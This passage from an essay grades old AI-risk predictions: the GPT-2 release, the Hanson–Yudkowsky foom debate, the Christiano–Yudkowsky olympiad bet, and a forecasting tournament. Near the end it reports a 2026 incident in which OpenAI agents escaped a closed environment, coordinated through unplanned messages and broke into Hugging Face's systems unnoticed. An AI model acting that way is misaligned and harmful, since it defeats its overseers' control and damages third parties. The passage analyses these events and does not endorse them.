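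People have since used much more capable language models to write phishing messages, spam and propaganda. This shows that OpenAI named the right kinds of misuse, but not that GPT-2 was good enough to be worth misusing, or that delaying it for nine months did any good. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, has more or less said so. In a retrospective quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he compares forecasting AI risks to trading in financial markets, where someone may have the right idea about the future but has little chance of getting the timing right. OpenAI gave no dates or probabilities in 2019, so it deserves only limited credit for predicting what happened later.

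The decision itself has to be judged on what OpenAI knew in February 2019. OpenAI could release the model later but could not take it back once released. Waiting delayed other researchers' work by some months, which was a small loss if serious misuse seemed at all likely. But OpenAI expected others to reproduce the model, so it could not hope to gain much time. The decision seems defensible on those grounds, though the publicity was harder to justify. Oren Etzioni, whose institute also released a language model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

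Clark also gave a reason for the delay that doesn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. He told the magazine that AI researchers would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Like the "right mistake" defence that Tetlock's experts used, this reason may justify the delay but not the forecast of misuse.

In a 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI criticized its own handling of GPT-2 as an example of treating an AI system with caution "disproportionate" to its apparent power. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Miles Brundage, who had helped write the 2019 announcement, objected. Brundage granted that releasing the model at once would probably have been fine, but asked what evidence showed beforehand that the caution was disproportionate. He was in effect accusing the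 company of outcome bias. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, warns against concluding that OpenAI did something stupid without working out exactly why the decision was a mistake.

People still cite OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 when they argue about newer warnings. In 2026, Thickstun's *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story* used it as a reason to doubt OpenAI's account of hacking by its own AI agents, since investors may take a claim that AI is dangerous as a claim that it is powerful. It is sensible to ask who benefits from a warning, but the 2026 account described something that had already happened and that investigators could check, whereas the 2019 warning was a forecast of what other people might do with a model.

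## Grading AI safety debates on predictions that have resolved

People who cite the warning about GPT-2 as a reason to doubt newer warnings are judging a forecaster by an old forecast. A historian can do the same with the people who have argued longest about whether advanced AI will be a catastrophe. Nobody can yet say who is right about that, but these people also predicted how AI would develop, and some of those predictions have resolved.

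In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began a long argument of this kind on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky worked at the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which at the time hoped to build a self-improving AI. The two men debated in person in 2011, and Yudkowsky added a technical report in 2013. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects all of this.

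"Foom" is the sudden rise that Yudkowsky expected. An AI would become good enough at AI research to improve its own design, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next. Within weeks or hours it could be far more intelligent than anything else, even if it had started on one computer in a basement. Hanson also thought that machine intelligence would make the economy grow much faster, but he expected many AIs to improve together, along with their owners and the economy, so that no single AI would get far ahead of the others.

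### One book and one question

In 2023 a reviewer on the online forum LessWrong graded Yudkowsky's and Hanson's predictions from the book in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. The reviewer used only this text of about 700 pages to avoid searching years of other writing for remarks that made one man look good. The reviewer counted only predictions for which the 15 years since had provided strong evidence, and mostly ones that the men had made more than once.

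For each prediction, the reviewer asked which man's view would have made the outcome more surprising. This is an informal version of the logarithmic score. Neither man had put a probability on most of his claims, so the reviewer had to judge how confident each had been.

Five predictions seemed fairly easy to judge. One concerned Cyc, a project in which people enter facts by hand into a huge database so that a program can reason from them. Yudkowsky's view of it held up better than Hanson's. Hanson admired the size of the database and expected serious AI projects to import it. Yudkowsky thought the program might understand a little mathematics, but that "the rest of Cyc is bogus". He suggested replacing every English name in the database with a random string to see what the program could still do. Today's leading systems learn from text and don't need Cyc. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that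 Cyc might hold too little information, or hold it in the wrong format.

Yudkowsky also did better on whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in detail and running the copy on a computer. Hanson thought emulations were slightly more likely to arrive before AI that people had programmed, while Yudkowsky expected AI first. AI now looks far closer, but the reviewer gave Yudkowsky only a little credit because both men were very unsure about timing. If Hanson had given AI a 45% chance of coming first and Yudkowsky had given it 80%, AI coming first would put Yudkowsky ahead by log₂(0.80 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.8 bits.

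Hanson won the other three calls. One was about whether AIs could share what they had learned. Yudkowsky pointed out that researchers in 2008 used many incompatible designs. He thought even two AIs of the same design would form their own concepts, so their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Hanson replied that most technologies begin in many forms and then converge, as cars did after some early ones ran on steam. By 2023 most leading AI systems were neural networks, and most of those used one design, the transformer. Engineers routinely took what a network had learned in one task and reused it in another. They could also merge two image generators by averaging their weights, if both had started from the same model.

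Yudkowsky expected improvements to one AI not to carry over to others, for much the same reason. The reviewer judged Hanson right on this point too, because a better transformer helps with speech, images and text.

The last of the five was about whether progress would come mainly from better algorithms or from more computing power. Yudkowsky thought algorithms mattered far more. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a human's. Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously", which is close to what happened. The network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest ran on graphics processors, which let its designers make it much bigger and still train it in a week. From then until 2020, the computing power researchers used for training doubled about every six months.

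### A narrow verdict for Hanson

The reviewer concluded that Hanson "probably does a little better", but could imagine arguments for anything from a draw to a clear win. Someone who gave Cyc enough weight might call it a draw, but the reviewer thought computing power mattered more. The reviewer also warned that the predictions were few and that the most likely mistake was missing some. The reviewer had only skimmed parts of the book that seemed irrelevant, such as those on the origin of life.

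Counting the calls as three to two exaggerates the evidence for Hanson. Two of his three wins depend on researchers having settled on one kind of neural network. If they had kept using incompatible designs, he would probably have lost both, so a fair scorer would count the two calls as little more than one. That leaves the men about level on the number of calls, and the verdict for Hanson depends on giving extra weight to the call about computing power. That seems reasonable, because computing power has shaped AI since 2012 more than Cyc or brain emulation has.

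The reviewer's question about how surprised a reader in 2008 would have been also invites hindsight bias. Fischhoff's students were bad at judging what people who didn't know the outcome had expected. Hanson's remark about old methods and cheap hardware stands out today because of what came later, but a reader in 2011, when he wrote it, might have passed over it.

Hanson made a related point in the debate. He argued that people can't tell a theory that really explains the past from one fitted to it afterwards, so they should rely on ideas that have already made successful predictions. He used standard economics, while Yudkowsky reasoned from human evolution and brain sizes. The reviewer thought the results supported Hanson's policy. They support it only weakly, because there are so few independent results, but in 2008 others could at least check Hanson's reasons, for example by looking up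 whether earlier technologies had converged.

### Harder calls, and a claim that was not in the book

The reviewer gave no firm verdict on some other disagreements, including how much an AI would need to learn from human knowledge. Hanson thought it would need a great deal, while Yudkowsky thought the right design could do without most of it. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky said this looked much more like his view than Hanson's. Hanson answered that he had always allowed for quick progress by narrow programs. GPT-4, a far more general program, learned from a large share of what people have written. The reviewer leaned towards Hanson if language models turn out to matter more than game-playing programs for future AI, but in 2023 was unsure that they would.

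Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how many discoveries separated the AI of 2008 from human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky said about ten, or perhaps only one or two important ones. Hanson expected thousands of small improvements, as with aircraft. The reviewer favoured Hanson on how engineers make progress, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred small ways. But if "few insights" means that a simple design can do many things, the evidence favours Yudkowsky, because the transformer is such a design.

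Yudkowsky later claimed credit for a prediction of that kind. In a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he recalled telling Hanson that people can design cars without a special part of the brain for it, which hinted that one mind could handle many fields. By his account, GPT-3 turned out simpler and more general than even he had argued, while Hanson had thought nothing like it should exist. The reviewer searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" but could not find the argument.

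The reviewer did find a claim that a human-level AI would have to be able to learn many different jobs. That is a prediction about breadth, not about the simplicity of the design. Yudkowsky may have made the point about cars elsewhere, and a word search can miss a paraphrase. Still, people who recalled their forecasts of Nixon's trips made errors in the same direction, so a historian should not score the prediction until somebody finds it in a text from the time.

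### What commenters disputed

Many LessWrong readers disagreed with the supposedly easy calls, and several would have given the one on sharing knowledge to Yudkowsky. They pointed out that companies mostly train each new model from scratch and throw the old one away, and that averaging weights works only for models with a common starting point. Others answered that engineers had joined language models to image models, and that hobbyists were improving small models by training them on text from GPT-4. The two groups largely agreed on what engineers could do but disagreed about whether it amounted to the easy sharing Hanson had predicted. The book has no standard for how easy sharing had to be.

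In response to the prediction about computing power, one commenter imagined sending powerful modern chips back to 2008 and, separately, sending only the research papers that explain today's methods. The commenter thought people would get further with the papers. This may be true, but nobody can test it, just as nobody can test the claim that neural networks could have succeeded in the 1960s. Another commenter pointed out that a laptop can run a language model that has already been trained. That is much less than Yudkowsky claimed, because the models that fit on a laptop in 2023 were far weaker than the best ones and could not keep learning.

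Another complaint was that the reviewer had read Hanson too generously. Hanson's admiration for Cyc suggests that he expected engineers to build in knowledge by hand, skill by skill, and someone who expected that would have been surprised when a general method and a lot of hardware succeeded. This is a good objection, and it means that the Cyc call and the computing call partly test the same belief. It also means that Hanson's remark about hardware may have been a smaller part of his view than it looks in isolation.

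A prediction has resolved when its outcome is known under criteria that both sides would accept. Few of the five had fully resolved by that standard. One commenter said that the skill of writing things that later readers will take for correct predictions is like astrology. The commenter also suggested that if people still argue about the result after the date has passed, the original statement may never have been a forecast.

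### Two of the calls in late 2026

More evidence on computing power has since appeared. *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a test on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The testers had models write 32 solutions to a problem and pick the best in a knockout contest. This used 10 to 100 times as much computing and, the testers said, improved the results considerably. Using the same model more heavily is very much what Hanson had in mind. On the other side, a professor in Los Angeles claimed to have got gold-medal results from one of these models just by organising its work differently, although nobody had independently confirmed this.

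Hanson has therefore been more accurate than Yudkowsky about the role of computing power in AI's development so far. But Yudkowsky also made the narrower claim that better algorithms would matter most during an intelligence explosion, when AIs were doing the research. That claim could not have resolved by 2023, because people were still doing nearly all AI research.

Evidence that AIs do part of the research would not settle the question either. For the process to sustain itself, each improvement would have to speed up the next one enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or hardware. Yudkowsky also expected the rise to take weeks or hours, so slower progress would count against his prediction even if AIs did most of the research.

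The judgment on whether improvements spread has a similar gap between claim and evidence. Yudkowsky's argument was about changes that an AI makes to itself, but the reviewer graded it on changes that human engineers had made and often published. So far, no company seems to have kept its improvements to itself for long enough to leave the others behind. In the summer of 2025, systems from Google, OpenAI and a smaller company called Harmonic all solved the same five olympiad problems. Whether the companies shared ideas or worked separately on similar ones, none of them held the lead alone.

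| Yudkowsky's claim | The 2023 call | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky |
| AI will come before brain emulations | Yudkowsky, by a little | Likely, but not strictly resolved |
| AIs will not easily share what they have learned | Hanson | Hanson for closely related systems, disputed for others |
| Improvements to one AI will not help others much | Hanson | Hanson for improvements that people make, open for those an AI makes |
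| Algorithms matter far more than computing power | Hanson | Hanson so far, open for AIs that do their own research |

The 2023 verdict still holds, but only for how AI developed while people did the research. Hanson is still slightly ahead on that, mainly because of computing power. Citing the verdict as evidence that a foom won't happen goes too far, because the two predictions most relevant to a foom are still unresolved for AIs that do their own research.

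### A bet on the mathematics olympiad

A forecaster who states a probability and a deadline spares later readers most of this interpretation. In November 2021 Yudkowsky had difficulty finding something to bet on with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress. He suggested betting on whether the world economy would double within a four-year period before the world ended, which he thought was more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until just before the end of the world.

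Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Christiano set out the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win a gold medal at it. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano then used exactly 8% and 16% to work out what each result would be worth.

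If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, and would lead by

log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

If none did, the relevant probabilities were the ones they had given to failure, 92% for Christiano and 84% for Yudkowsky. Christiano would then lead by

log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) = log₂ 1.095 ≈ 0.13 bits,

or about an eighth of a bit. The stakes were unequal because both men thought gold unlikely. Failure would have surprised neither of them, so it could not have said much about which was the better forecaster.

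The bet was also unlikely to reveal much. If Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right, he could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. On a question where one of them said a third and the other two thirds, either result would have shifted the score by one bit, and the one whose probability was right could have expected to gain a third of a bit, nearly seven times as much. Christiano said he would have preferred his own figure to be closer to 50%.

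Christiano first wrote that someone who had trusted the two men equally should, after a gold medal, give Yudkowsky's opinions twice the weight of his own. A reader objected that 1.05 times would be more accurate, since neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the advice to a footnote. Someone replied in the same thread that the bet compared a few hours' thought by each man, when people want to know whose picture of AI is better. The reader was right to object, because although one bit correctly measures how the two numbers did, the numbers came only partly from the theories behind them.

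A commenter predicted 30% in advance, higher than either of them, but could give no reason except a feeling that the problem would be easier than most people thought. By the logarithmic score, the commenter beat Yudkowsky by log₂(0.30 ÷ 0.16), or 0.9 bits. A person can do well on one question without good grounds, as Keller did with his grudge against the supplier.

### What the gold medals showed

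In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. Christiano conceded the bet, which earned Yudkowsky one bit of epistemic credit.

Even these terms left some room for argument. The official challenge that inspired the bet required the developers to release the AI publicly before the contest, which Yudkowsky thought was a silly obstacle. He had said he would stand by his probability that the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano's version required an AI built before the contest. The difference mattered to people betting play money on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the prediction market Manifold. Early in 2025 they argued about whether a new model that did well on the 2024 problems should count.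 Christiano told them it would not, and that only the 2025 contest was left. A historian of the foom debate would find it harder to establish what counted as "easily".

The win was worth a bit in the contest between the forecasters, but it was weaker evidence about AI. Epoch AI argued soon afterwards that the medals were weak evidence about whether AI had become more capable at mathematics, because the 2025 problems were unusual. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems on a scale where 50 is "brutal". The olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 he rated five of them between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50. The AI systems solved all but the sixth.

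Google had announced in May that one of its models had solved a problem from the American national contest rated 30 for difficulty, and in 2024 its specialised system AlphaProof solved an olympiad problem rated 40. The five problems the models solved in 2025 were all easier than either. If the contest had included one more hard problem instead of a medium one, the same systems might have missed gold, and Christiano would have won his eighth of a bit. Epoch AI did credit the models with reliability, since they had only one try at each problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

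Christiano foresaw in 2022 how he might lose. He explained that with several contests to try, an AI was fairly likely to get one easy set of problems, and he had raised his estimate for that reason. He was more confident that AI would fail to solve the hardest problem, giving it only a 4% chance of doing so in any of the four years. In 2025 no AI solved it. But Yudkowsky had given no probability for the hardest problem, so there was no opposing forecast against which Christiano's could earn bits.

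The bet was more informative than most because Christiano also wrote down beforehand what he would conclude from losing. A gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff, a sudden jump in AI ability of the kind Yudkowsky expected, from 30% to 50%. He thought it would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort than on slow, smooth improvement as models grew. But it would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields where many people compete, he wrote, because few researchers had been working on proofs. He would draw no conclusion from a silver medal.

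Under that plan, Christiano should have moved a good way towards Yudkowsky's view of takeoff after the result. But he had reason to move less, because the result looks more like steady progress in a crowded field than a jump. An AI reached the silver standard in 2024, and more than one company reached gold at the same time a year later. A model that was already public solved the hardest of the five problems and came close on two others. Christiano could not have allowed for this when he made the plan in 2022, because he did not know how a win would come about. After the result, one reader of the original post admitted to having lost track of which theories the two men disagreed about.

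### A verdict that failed over attribution

Sometimes people mostly agree about what happened but can't grade a forecast because they disagree about who predicted what. In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that language models such as GPT-4 were evidence against what MIRI's researchers had said for years about human values.

Yudkowsky often argued that human values are complicated. In one of his best-known essays, someone asks a wish-granting device to get their mother out of a burning building, and the device could do this by throwing her out. The person also wanted her alive and unhurt but didn't say so, and nobody could list everything they want. Nate Soares of MIRI made the same point in a 2017 talk, using the example of Mickey Mouse ordering an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and getting a flood. GPT-4, however, mostly does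 what people mean, and it gives sensible answers when asked whether an outcome would be good or bad.

Yudkowsky replied that he had "never since 1996" thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what humans approve of. He thought the hard part was making it care. In his view, the complexity of values mattered because it made the right values a small target, which an AI was unlikely to hit by chance. He added that if a close reading of his old work led to the opposite conclusion, the reader should start again.

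Barnett answered that he had never claimed otherwise, and his post confirms this. His claim was about getting a usable statement of human values, a function that takes an outcome and returns how good it is. This requires more than an AI that understands what people value, since it may not tell them or may lie about it, but it doesn't require the AI to care about those values. MIRI's researchers had written about this problem. Barnett said they had treated it as hard and that GPT-4 came close to solving it, performing about as well as an ordinary person. He agreed that this did not show how to make an AI care about human values.

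Their own texts support both sides. In a 2016 paper, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", which fits Barnett's account. In its 2017 research agenda, MIRI called it implausible that anyone could write out people's full intentions for a machine. But it then compared values with pictures of cats, which nobody can define in a program but a machine can learn to recognise from examples. GPT-4 also learned from examples, so it doesn't refute that passage. MIRI also wrote in the agenda that an AI that could work out the intended goals would still have to be built to pursue them, which is what Yudkowsky said he had meant.

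Defenders of MIRI also denied that a usable function would help much. One compared asking GPT-4 what is good to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers, which a program could do just as easily without solving anything. Others replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and doesn't know the situation, and that a language model could be part of the AI itself. This disagreement is about how to make AI safe, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on what MIRI had said in 2016.

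A historian who divides the claim up can grade part of it.

| Claim | Did MIRI's researchers make it? | Does GPT-4 count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence would not understand human values | No, as Barnett and Yudkowsky agree | The question does not arise |
| AI would not handle language this well until it could match people at science | Two of them expected something like it | Yes |
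| It is hard to get a usable statement of human values | Yes, though they dispute how much depended on it | Partly, if an ordinary person's standard is enough |
| It is hard to make an AI care about human values | Yes | Not on Barnett's argument, which leaves it open |

On the second claim, Barnett quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, and that this changed some of their ideas. Barnett also found a 2010 exchange in which someone remarked that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky answered "Well said." A historian can cite the remark as something Yudkowsky endorsed in passing, but not as his own forecast.

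A year later, in a comment on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett stood by his claim but said that careless wording had made the misreading predictable. By then Yudkowsky had added a note to the essay about the burning building, denying that it was about what an AI could understand. One reader, who thought the essay was plainly a parable about AI, suspected that people overestimate how well they remember what Yudkowsky wrote more than ten years earlier. This reader argued that someone who has just read the old essays knows their contents better than someone who read them in 2008. That applies to authors too, which is a good reason to rely on the text, although the text of a parable may not show which argument its author meant it to support.

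Barnett had to assemble MIRI's position from a talk, a paper, a research agenda and some essays by several people over a decade, whereas the reviewer of Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate could search one book. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) still complained that there was no standard argument to answer and no single text uniting the people who worry about AI. They had an interest in the dispute, since they published the essay through their company, Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world. But Yudkowsky and Soares had by then published a book, so anyone who later grades their predictions can at least start by quoting it.

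## Giving verdicts on AI risk while the outcome is open

People grade old predictions partly to decide whom to believe about the future. In April 2025, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander introduced *AI 2027*, a new forecast by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo that Alexander had helped write. In the forecast, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. As a reason to take it seriously, Alexander cited a 2021 blog post in which Kokotajlo had described the next five years of AI. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo had got nearly all of it right so far, apart from a few errors such as predicting a rise in AI-written propaganda that never came.

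This way of choosing whom to believe works only if people who are right about the next few years also tend to be right about the long run. Nobody can test that yet for AI risk. Researchers can test a weaker condition, which is that people with good short-run records agree about the long run. If they don't, knowing who has a good record isn't enough to choose a long-run view.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

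The best evidence comes from *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's account of a tournament it ran in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had records of accurate short-range forecasts, and 89 experts. Over four months they gave probabilities for questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

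Four of the resolved questions concerned how well AI would do on tests. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages. The fourth was the gold medal at the mathematics olympiad. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened, with the experts' lead on the logarithmic score:

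| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 bits |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.8 bits |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 bits |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 bits |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The leads add up to 6 bits, which would multiply the odds in the experts' favour by 64 if the questions were unrelated. But they are closely related. AI improved faster than either group expected, which explains all four results, so the true lead is probably nearer 2 bits than 6. The experts didn't foresee the results either, since they gave each one less than an even chance.

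The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their lead on AI may partly reflect a general habit of expecting progress.

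Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it didn't beat the extended trend either.

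The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their beliefs about long-run risks, including risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants held no distinctive view of these risks.

So this tournament doesn't show that good forecasters are worried about AI, or that they aren't. It is much weaker evidence for the claim that short-run skill has nothing to do with judging long-run risk, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. If real skill had a correlation of 0.3 with beliefs about risk, and skill accounted for a quarter of the variation in scores and luck for the rest, the expected correlation between scores and beliefs would be only 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. With 169 people, chance alone produces a correlation within about 0.15 of zero 95% of the time, so the tournament would have missed a real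 link of that size about half the time.

The participants were also all fairly good forecasters. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, and a wider range of ability might have revealed a pattern. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly, so people could score well by predicting more of the same. That skill is of little help in judging whether something unprecedented will happen.

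One remedy is to ask more questions that resolve soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, to learn which kinds of forecaster deserve more weight on distant ones. It cites Jacob Steinhardt's experiment from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters underestimated AI's test scores by the widest margin and were still doing so in the second year, after machine learning researchers had improved. Superforecasters have now underestimated AI progress in two separate exercises. That is a good reason to discount their forecasts of test scores, but a weaker reason to discount their views on catastrophe, because someone could predict test scores perfectly without knowing whether people will be able to control an AI that passes all the tests.

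The next tournament questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the experts gain log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits, on the superforecasters. If he hasn't, the superforecasters gain log₂(0.99 ÷ 0.91), or 0.12 bits, on the experts.

### How much survival counts against a warning

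Warnings of catastrophe have the same lopsided scoring. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by a certain date and another gives 1%. If the date passes quietly, the second forecaster leads by

log₂(0.99 ÷ 0.90) = log₂ 1.1 ≈ 0.14 bits.

If the catastrophe happens, the first leads by

log₂(0.10 ÷ 0.01) = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

Someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should, after a period without a catastrophe, be 52% confident in the lower figure. Twenty-four such periods in a row, with both forecasters repeating their numbers each time, would provide as much evidence as one catastrophe. If each period lasted a decade, that would take 240 years.

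If the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will survive to record the 3.3 bits by which the 10% forecaster beat the 1% forecaster. Any historian who compares the two will therefore find the 1% forecaster ahead, even if 10% was exactly right. In that case the 10% forecaster's expected advantage was 0.1 × 3.3 − 0.9 × 0.14, or about 0.2 bits, but all of the gain comes from the outcome that no historian survives. A historian who adds up many such comparisons and counts each as a win will favour low numbers for a reason unrelated to judgement. Historians can reduce this bias by counting each outcome without a catastrophe as only 0.14 bits.

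A year without a catastrophe does little to settle who was right about AI risk. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) reports that his former colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Coxon gave a date but no probability, so he would not be proved wrong if what "could" happen didn't. Hubinger gave both a probability and a time frame. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over the decade, each year without a catastrophe favors a forecast of 1% for the same period by only about 0.014 bits, so a columnist would have almost no grounds for declaring Hubinger refuted in September 2027.

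A forecast of disaster is more open to being judged wrong when it gives a higher probability over a shorter period. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who that November gave a "maybe 20%" chance that AI would make normal life impossible within a year. If that doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 1% will outscore him by log₂(0.99 ÷ 0.80), or 0.31 bits. Shlegeris also included outcomes with survivors, such as collateral damage from released bioweapons or major wars, so if he is right, someone could be alive to credit him, although people might disagree about what counts as normal life.

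Humanity's survival can count heavily against a forecaster who was nearly certain of doom and named a date. According to Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Eliezer Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". If that meant a 99% probability, a rival who said 10% outscored him by log₂(0.90 ÷ 0.01), or 6.5 bits, when 2011 arrived. That is a very bad score for one forecast, and a fair reason to doubt his confidence in later ones. Shariatmadari adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right, since the old error doesn't refute a new argument that others can check.

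Forecasters risk little by claiming near certainty if they give no date. A New York Times reporter recalls in *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025) that Yudkowsky, at their first meeting, told him there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him. Because that forecast has no deadline, only the reporter's death from another cause would count against it. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) opens with a 2022 post in which a founder of Yudkowsky's institute called it "obvious" that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. That prediction has no deadline either, and its author published it on April Fool's Day, so a historian would first have to decide whether to count it as a forecast.

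Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, says in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. Like Hansen's emission scenarios, this claim is conditional, so years in which nobody builds such an AI are not evidence for or against it.

### A verdict from March 2026

Even so, several writers declared winners in 2026. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, gave one of the bluntest verdicts in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He quoted an essay by the policy writer Casey Mock, who called the "doomer" community's predictions "nearly without exception, wrong".

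Mock and Marcus had different predictions in mind. Mock says the doomers imagined officials who respond sensibly to careful arguments, and did not foresee a defence secretary like Pete Hegseth, who turned on Anthropic when it refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance or for drones that no human controls. Marcus objects to the timing, and reprints a passage he drafted in the summer of 2025 saying that forecasts of AGI within two or three years "don't even pass the sniff test". He listed what language models still did badly, such as counting letters, telling the time and keeping to the legal moves in chess.

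Forecasts made in the summer of 2025 for two or three years ahead could not have failed by March 2026, because they run until 2027 or 2028. Marcus was therefore predicting that they would fail, and his list was his evidence. The list was reasonable evidence when he wrote it, though some of it was soon out of date. He was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which language models acted without human intervention, a claim that would have been difficult to make a few months later.

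Marcus also argues that the doomers' warnings made AI companies rich and persuaded governments that they needed the technology. If so, the warnings helped bring about the danger they described. He may be right, but that depends on how much money and attention the companies would have attracted without the warnings, which nobody can observe.

On the main question, he agrees with the people he criticises more than the headline suggests. He wants much more work on AI safety, and says that even ten or twenty years would not be long. Writers who cite him as evidence against AI risk have mistaken a disagreement about timing for one about whether the danger is real.

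### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, got out of a closed environment at OpenAI. They exchanged messages that OpenAI had not planned for, coordinated their actions, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Singal reports in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it.

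People had argued for years about whether AI agents would take serious unauthorised actions outside a test. In this incident they did, which settles the question. The incident also shows that a leading company could fail to notice such actions, at least once.

An incident with an early AI system does not settle whether people can control more advanced AI, because engineers often learn to control a technology by watching early versions go wrong. A world in which they eventually succeed with AI would probably contain incidents too. The incident is evidence that control will fail only to the extent that it was more likely in a world where control fails than in one where it succeeds. Suppose it was 90% likely if control fails and 60% likely if control succeeds. The odds of failure should then be multiplied by 1.5, and someone who had put the probability of failure at 10% should raise it to about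 14%. If the incident was only 30% likely where control succeeds, the same person should raise it to 25%. If it was equally likely in both worlds, they should stay at 10%.

Losing control of an AI system would not necessarily lead to catastrophe, because people might regain control or stop building such systems. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the incident, wrote that it felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. She was describing how close the incident came to a takeover, not how probable a takeover is, and nobody has seen a full takeover to compare it with. Her statement can be a sincere and well-informed report of alarm, but a reader who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% can't work out from it whether to raise that to 14% or to 25%.

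### Three verdicts from September

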